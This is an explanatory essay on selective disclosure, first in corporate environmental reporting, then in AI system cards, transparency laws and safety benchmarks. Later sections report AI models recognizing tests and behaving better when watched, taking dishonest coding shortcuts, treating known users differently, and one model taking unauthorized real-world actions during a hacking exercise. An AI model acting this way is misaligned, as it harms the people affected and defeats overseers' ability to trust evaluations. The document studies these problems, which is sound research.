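*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, attributes the pattern to scrutiny. Heavy polluters have more to gain from greenwashing, but regulators and activists watch them more closely and are more likely to catch them. This agrees with Lyon and Maxwell's prediction about companies with poor records.

The finding is less secure because some heavy polluters may have counted as candid without any fear of exposure. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score, which counts as candid, because those emissions do most of its damage. But companies commonly reported greenhouse gases in those years. The analysis adjusted for industry and for whether a country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

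A company that publishes nothing scores 0, the same as one that publishes everything. Excluding the companies that had published nothing barely changed the results, so they don't explain the pattern. But the study can't show whether scrutiny frightened some companies into publishing nothing.

### True reductions and rising emissions

A clear example of selective disclosure comes from a registry that the US Department of Energy set up under a 1992 law. Companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions, either for the whole company or only for individual projects. A utility that emits 100 million tons a year could improve one plant, saving 2 million tons, and open another that adds 5 million. It could then truthfully report a reduction of 2 million tons in a year when its total emissions rose to 103 million.

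By 1999, according to NRDC, an American environmental group, a hundred power companies had reported emissions reductions from more than 450 projects. But the industry's total carbon dioxide emissions were 20.3% higher than in 1990.

The industry total doesn't show whether the companies on the registry were responsible, so Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what companies reported with what they actually emitted. From 1995 to 2003, the electric utilities on the registry reported reductions, but their combined emissions rose, while the utilities that stayed off the registry reduced theirs. A reader who trusted the registry would therefore have preferred the group whose emissions rose. Joining had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed.

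Kim and Lyon also found that participants tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, and that firms facing more pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join. Kim and Lyon suggest that these groups saw the registry as greenwash. If so, the groups' suspicion was justified, and the companies they discouraged were staying out of a misleading program rather than withholding anything very useful.

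The Department of Energy adopted rules on certification and independent verification in 2006 and proposed to rescind them in 2025. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*.

An AI developer could mislead the public with true statements by announcing each weakness it fixes but never reporting how often its models misbehave overall. Even if every fix is real, the next model might still misbehave more often than the last.

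### Companies that keep quiet about good news

A later paper, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014), looked at individual participants in the same registry and found that although many had overstated their reductions, many others had understated them. Growing companies were more likely to exaggerate, which Kim and Lyon attribute to their need for permits and good relations with regulators. Companies with low profits in newly deregulated markets were more likely to understate, perhaps because their shareholders regarded environmental spending as wasteful. Outside scrutiny weakened the effects of both growth and profits, so it seems to have reduced both overstatement and understatement.

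Fear of critics can also keep a company quiet. In the LSE Business Review, Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis summarize their research on members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which lists companies that qualified as sustainability leaders. They searched the companies' reports and press releases from 1999 to 2014 for mentions of membership. The share that publicized it rose from 15% in the first year to 78% in the last, but companies that had recently had an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or something similar were less likely to mention it.

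The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years and publicized its membership every year except during a two-year period when it faced a lawsuit over plans to build a campus in an environmentally sensitive area. Carlos and Lewis conclude that such companies feared accusations of hypocrisy more than they valued the praise. This is good evidence that companies go silent in response to criticism, because these companies had earned the distinction and had publicized it at other times. But a company's lawyers might also advise it to say nothing about the environment during an environmental lawsuit, which would produce the same pattern.

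A broader claim is that the companies doing the most hold back from publicizing it, a practice now called greenhushing. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, a 2026 manuscript, tests this on 1,512 large listed companies from 2003 to 2022. It scores each company from 0 to 1 on 21 yes-or-no questions about internal action, such as whether it has committed to reducing pollution. Another 24 questions cover external action, such as whether it has reported on its efforts to cut greenhouse gases. External action rises with internal action up to a turning point, then falls. That point is about 0.80 on the internal scale in the simpler analyses, 0.72 when the analysis allows for fixed differences between companies, and 0.45 when it also adjusts for the previous year's external score.

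A turning point that moves this much is not very convincing. The fitted curve has to bend, so it can turn down at the end even when the real relationship only levels off. When the researchers instead sorted companies into ten bands by internal action, disclosure fell in the upper bands only if they adjusted for the previous year's disclosure. Without that adjustment, it kept rising, but at a slowing rate. The average company scored 0.41 on internal action, so even a real turning point at 0.80 would affect only a minority. Some good companies probably do keep quiet about their work, but the study doesn't establish that the best ones generally do.

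Given these studies, a company that is silent about safety may have failed a test, never run it, or gotten good results but worried about its critics or shareholders. Critics can make silence easier to interpret by asking for the list of tests, and they do less damage if they attack a specific omission instead of anyone who makes a claim. A developer that publishes eight results and omits two still tells the public more than one that publishes none, so it makes little sense to criticize only the first.

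### What a favorable selection costs

Suppose a careful company's model has an 80% chance of passing any one of a set of independent safety tests, and a hollow company's model has a 20% chance. Each test costs $100,000. To collect three passes, the careful company needs an average of 3.75 tests, costing $375,000, and the hollow company needs 15, costing $1.5 million. Both sums are small compared with the $50 million that a reputation for safety was worth in the last section's example, so both companies will publish three true and favorable results. The hollow company can spend less if it already knows which tests are easy.

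If each company instead had to name ten tests in advance and publish every result, the careful company would pass at least eight 68% of the time, and the hollow company would do so about once in 13,000 attempts.

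## What developers publish with a model, and how to read it

Readers of a new AI model's safety results usually have a system card, which the developer finishes after seeing the results. Few also have a list of tests that the developer fixed in advance. Some cards run to hundreds of pages, so a practical way to judge one is to pick a single claim and trace it back to the tests.

### Following one claim through one card

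Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. One of the card's most important claims is that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross a threshold Anthropic calls CB-2. A model crosses it if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

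Four tests bear most directly on the claim.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts plan a catastrophic attack with the model and rate its help | A scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the help of a world-leading expert | Median of 2 from the biologists; nobody gave a 4 |
| Biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, plan a defense against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours | Two teams with plant-disease specialists, three with general microbiologists | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had them |
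| The model designs RNA sequences and predicts how sequences will score in an experiment | 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction |
| The model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble | A public AI model of proteins | Better than the public model |

For the two automated tests, in the last two rows, Anthropic defines levels of "notable capability". Mythos 5.1 exceeded the level for virus shells and the lower of two levels for RNA. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it treats the tests as early indicators and bases its conclusion mainly on weaknesses that people noticed while working with the model. The model rarely had new ideas, went along with badly framed questions, sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and gave guesses as if they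 were firm figures. This is a reasonable way to decide, since designing a sequence is a small part of making a weapon, but it makes the conclusion a matter of judgment.

The crop exercise is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model. Anthropic agrees with the organizer, Frontier Design Group, that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. The result may not count for much, because there were only five teams, they wrote plans that nobody had to carry out in a laboratory, and a plant-disease specialist isn't necessarily one of the world's leading experts. Still, the exercise's inclusion suggests that Anthropic wasn't selecting only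 favorable facts.

A low score means little if the testers didn't try hard to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. Anthropic's red teamers (people who look for ways to misuse a model) had web search and research tools, and they mostly used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. On the RNA task, the model made eight attempts of up to two hours each. In a separate condition, it had up to 24 hours and could study eight graded reports from an earlier model.

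That is a serious effort, but the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on weaknesses the red teamers found in this version, which it suspects are less pronounced in the released model. It reports seeing similar weaknesses there, but says the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

Anthropic states in the summary of its findings that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. Using that version makes sense, because a model that refuses to answer will look less capable than it is, but anyone who read only the summary would think all the scores came from the final version.

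The card is least informative about what would have changed the decision. An expert rating of 4 would presumably have mattered, but Anthropic doesn't state how many such ratings would have been enough, or how it would have weighed them against the other results. This omission mattered less than usual because Anthropic applied its expanded biology safeguards anyway. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2.

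Cards can also change after release. According to the change log for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI removed a comparison chart on September 9, and on September 22 it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. Anyone quoting the launch-day card may repeat a number that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the log, since few people would otherwise know about the corrections.

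### A standard for reporting tests

Readers can ask the same questions of any card, and a published checklist exists for one kind of test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 things that a developer should report about a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, for chemical or biological danger. They cover

- how the test relates to a real threat, with an example question;
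- how many questions it has and who or what graded the answers;
- which version of the model took it, with which safeguards on and how much elicitation;
- the scores, with their uncertainty;
- how people do on the same test;
- what the developer concluded, and what result would have led it to conclude otherwise.

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as human or automatic grading, so the total is 23 if each pair is counted once. STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer could earn full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test.

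In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three because the cards were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one card for some test, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met by any card. For its best-reported test, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 card 11 of 23 and the Gemini card 5 of 19.

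These scores are a little harsh, because all three companies published their cards before the checklist existed. Reed and colleagues also had to use judgment in scoring, though they discussed their disagreements and let the companies respond. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

Their examples show why the missing details matter. The Gemini card compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

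The o3 system card reported a score of 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so there is no sign of deception. But people who saw the two identical scores would have wrongly concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

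None of the three cards gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have overturned the company's conclusion. Anthropic's 2026 card gives good human comparisons for several tests, but it still doesn't clearly state what would have changed the company's conclusion.

### How much companies disclose overall

STREAM looks closely at one kind of test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers everything a company discloses about its main model, scoring 13 companies on 100 items that range from the sources of training data to whistleblower protection. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

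The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so 2025 looks like a steep fall. Part of it may be due to changes in the measurement. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025 was the first year with revised criteria. The researchers also added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and in 2024 all the scored companies did so. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 edition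 but not for 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and the new criteria probably don't explain all of those drops.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They were more open about tests for dangerous abilities, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company disclosed enough about the overlap between its training data and the tests for outsiders to tell how much of the test material a model had been trained on.

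A high score on the index isn't evidence that a model is safe, because the items include water use and an organization chart, and IBM could earn points for clearly describing a weak safeguard. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assessed OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and both companies have since released several newer models.

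### Late, thin and missing cards

Some models come out without a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called the release experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. Reports can also lack detail where it matters most. In 2025, Google DeepMind said publicly that its most powerful model might have dangerous biological abilities, but its report included almost nothing about the safeguards meant to contain them.

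A more recent dispute concerns Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

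A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that for seven days the public had only the old model's evaluations. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a model can also score much higher when it has more time to reason. Even if Google's account is right, Google asked people to rely on additional evaluations they couldn't read.

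A card can also be complete and still mislead someone who reads only the beginning. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that these safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework.

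### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with annual revenue over $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

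The law leaves much to the developer's judgment. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The dispute over Deep Think was about this kind of decision.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports required by New York and California as identical, so a company that complies in California should have little to add. But New York is creating an office that can write rules and could eventually require more.

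In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had two relevant duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). They must keep technical records on each model, and they must tell the public in outline what data they trained it on. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce risks. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than the public does.

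### Information or standard wording

Developers may respond to a law that requires a summary by publishing a very short one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't specify the standards or methods in it. A developer could perhaps comply by reporting that it had assessed catastrophic risks under its framework, found them acceptable, and used no outside evaluators. Only the last of these statements would be informative, since every company could copy the first two.

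Gallagher sees signs that legal duties encourage companies to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which she considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. But Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 refers to both documents and is more than 200 pages long, far longer than the law requires. The cards that Reed and colleagues examined came out before SB 53 took effect. So companies included the most useful details in today's cards mainly by choice, and they could remove them.

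European evidence is no clearer. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. But signing is voluntary, so companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

SB 53 probably does more good through its rules on timing and redactions. A developer can no longer lawfully publish its report weeks after releasing a new frontier model. If it redacts the report, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These rules create a dated record that would show what a company knew when it made a claim.

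### When withholding is reasonable

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A question from a bioweapons test might teach someone part of the process of making a weapon, and a full account of elicitation could help attackers get dangerous answers from the model. The methods may also be valuable to competitors. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic left out many of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research because it considered them sensitive.

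Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the questions and answers may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then do well from memory. The RNA and virus-shell tests used unpublished sequences, so Anthropic can be confident that Mythos 5.1 hadn't seen the answers. Keeping the sequences secret made the results more trustworthy, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

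As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the card. Reed and colleagues also want one example question from each test, with the name of the pathogen removed if necessary. A single question gives away much less than the whole test.

None of this justifies leaving out how well human experts did, how many questions a test had, or which version of the model was tested. It's also hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing what score would have changed the company's decision. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, but think it could still announce in advance roughly what would worry it, and revise this later.

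### What a card would cost to fake

A company that had done no serious safety work could probably meet the literal wording of SB 53 with a few pages and some staff time. Imitating the biology section of the Mythos 5.1 card would be riskier, because the company would have to invent a comparison with 57 people tested by Dyno Therapeutics and an exercise run by Frontier Design Group, and either organization could publicly deny the claim. Making up ratings from unnamed experts would be much safer, because the card would name no one who could deny them.

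A company could mislead readers without inventing anything by giving its model a real test with little time and no tools, then truthfully reporting the low score. This would cost less than testing properly, and readers could catch it only if the model card fully described how the company ran the test.

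## When a safety score measures safety

A developer can run a safety test properly, document every condition and still publish a score that has little to do with safety. The score may have gone up because the new model is better at tests in general, or the model may have behaved well because it recognized the test.

### Separating safety from ability

A model that understands questions better will do better on almost any benchmark, including one about ethics. In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability, a relationship they call the capabilities correlation. Their method has four steps.

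1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability test. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense.
2. Standardize each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test counts on the same scale.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out the most. A model's value on this sum is its capability score. (If there were only two tests and they were positively correlated, the weights would be equal, and the score would rank models by their average.)
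4. Give the same models a safety test, scored so that higher is safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Take five invented models, with 5 as the best rank:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
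|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Difference squared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

With only five models, a correlation that strong can arise by chance. Of the 120 ways to rank them by safety, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one about once in 15 tries.

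### The results from 2024

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models, all since superseded. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 capability tests, and for 78.3% in a separate group of 27 base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. So one number can summarize much of what these tests measure.

They report correlations as percentages, so the example's 0.8 would be 80%. They call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

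| Test | What earns a good score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI grader rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
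| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes common in the US | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from a stereotype | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests largely followed models' general ability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common measures of alignment at the time, and a developer could have raised its scores on both by training a larger model. By contrast, more capable chat models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help with a weapon.

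The choice of formula can make a gain in accuracy look like a gain in calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, also includes a term for accuracy. In the version that Ren and colleagues analyze, the first model gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A developer could present the drop from 0.24 to 0.09 as better calibration when only accuracy has improved. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

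### Later evidence

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 tests and analyzed the 48 tests with usable rankings. They found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The main findings held when they separately analyzed models from before and after October 2024, so the problem persisted beyond the models in the earlier study.

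Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, so a company that reports higher BBQ accuracy as reduced bias may be reporting better reasoning. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

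Tests with the same label, such as refusal or bias, also often ranked the same models differently. Tests that used an AI model as the grader tended to give similar results, whatever they were supposed to measure. Two bias tests can give different results and both be sound, since a model can be fair about race and unfair about age. But a claim that a model is "less biased" means little without the name of the test.

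### What a correlation can and cannot show

An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates highly with general capability. If larger models repeat fewer medical misconceptions, their users get fewer wrong answers, whether or not a safety team was responsible. But the correlation suggests that the improvement would probably have happened without any safety work, so a higher score is poor evidence that the company did any.

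Companies that train the most capable models may also have the largest safety teams, in which case capability and safety scores would rise together across companies even if greater capability did nothing for safety. Base models offer a partial check because developers do much of their safety training later. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation among base models was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, so safety teams probably don't explain most of the correlation for these tests.

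A correlation across many models is also a poor guide to how any two of them compare. In the five-model example, D is safer than E although E is more capable, so the overall correlation of 0.8 would mislead a customer choosing between them. A company that wants credit for its safety work should show that its model is safer than others of similar capability.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation can mean that the test measures a danger that grows with ability, so weak models score well because they are weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example that GPT-5 may rightly be judged worse than GPT-2, which wasn't capable of helping to design a weapon.

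Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found two striking cases among tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. AgentHarm asks an agent to do something harmful and measures how much of the task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, but the second-lowest score on a hard science exam. Its safety score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks.

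The other case is R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527 and its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was only 0.702.

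### How the choice of models changes the answer

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well models recognized harmless records in R-Judge and how well they did on AgentHarm. In their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a study that stopped at seven could have reported a trade-off that was probably noise.

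The correlation between general ability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the two figures may not really differ. Reports of a capabilities correlation should therefore list the models tested, and the 2024 percentages shouldn't be read as permanent properties of the tests.

Some safety scores vary in ways that ability doesn't explain. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence about that behavior, not about safety in general.

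### Models that recognize tests

Even a safety score that is uncorrelated with capabilities can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. This evaluation awareness helped make Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra inconclusive. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

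Considering that it might be in a test is weaker than believing it, and a model might believe it and behave the same anyway. But suppose the worst, that this model always behaves well when it considers the possibility. A developer runs 500 test cases and sees no misbehavior. The model considered that it might be in a test in about 480 of them, so only about 20 show how it acts when it doesn't. If it misbehaved in 14% of such cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 20 of them. With 500 such cases, a misbehavior rate of 0.6% would give the same chance.

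This can happen without anyone cheating or the model scheming. The model may just have learned to be careful in situations that look like tests.

Models' ability to recognize a test weakens a good score as evidence more than it weakens a bad one. Suppose half of all models are sound and pass a test 99% of the time. The other half are unsound and pass 30% of the time if they don't recognize the test, or 95% if they do.

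| | Unsound models don't recognize the test | Unsound models recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model that passed is sound | 77% | 51% |
| Chance that a model that failed is unsound | 99% | 83% |

When unsound models recognize the test, a pass barely raises the chance that a model is sound above the initial 50%. A failure is still strong evidence that the model is unsound.

A real incident supports taking failures seriously. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where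 it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or more awareness of tests. If the two organizations with the best access to the evidence can't agree, a reader of a system card is unlikely to be able to tell why from the score.

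### Measuring the effect of awareness

How often a model identifies a case as a possible test matters less than how that changes its behavior. The simplest way to measure the change is to run the same case twice, varying only the evidence that it is a test.

In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether telling a model that it was being benchmarked changed how often it took a dishonest shortcut in a programming task. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a reader who saw only the 7% would badly misjudge the newer model, and might think it had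 improved on its predecessor far more than it had.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's own card for the new models is less clear on this point. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing the figure, but cheema complains that the card gives little or no idea of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the safety scores for awareness and can only trust them less.

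Looking inside a model is worthwhile because the model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was in a test but didn't say so. A low rate of written suspicion is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't think it is being tested.

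### Models that recognize the user

A model may also adjust to the person it seems to be talking to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, published by the nonprofit Transluce in August 2026. They gave Claude the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 users in four groups: well-known people in AI, invented colleagues of those people, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were the same for every user and unrelated to who was asking.

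The differences were small on average but larger for some individuals. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would do in an ethical dilemma. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests with suspicion when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. In a comparison of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

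These are mostly differences in what models say about themselves, in low-stakes tasks, and Zhong and colleagues don't consider them obviously harmful so far. But they affect two kinds of safety claim. Many alignment tests use made-up people and companies, so they could miss behavior that depends on a real identity. And when a well-known safety researcher tries a new model and reports that it seems honest, the model may treat ordinary users slightly differently. The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so the researcher would be unlikely to notice.

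### Features that make a score harder to inflate

No single design deals with all these problems, but four features each deal with some of them.

| Feature | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | Answers memorized from training data | General ability; recognition of the test |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Choosing the most flattering measure afterwards | A measure that was wrong from the start |
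| Attacks by paid outsiders | Defenses that work only against familiar attacks | Attackers with more time or skill |
| Rates measured in real use | Artificial test situations | Rare disasters; harm nobody notices |

Suppose a model would score 60% on a 200-question test it had never seen, but half the questions have leaked into its training data and it remembers the answers. It will get all 100 leaked questions and 60 of the others right, for a score of 80%. It would still get only 60% on new, secret questions. But those questions have to be secret from the developer as well as the public, and developers write many of their own safety tests.

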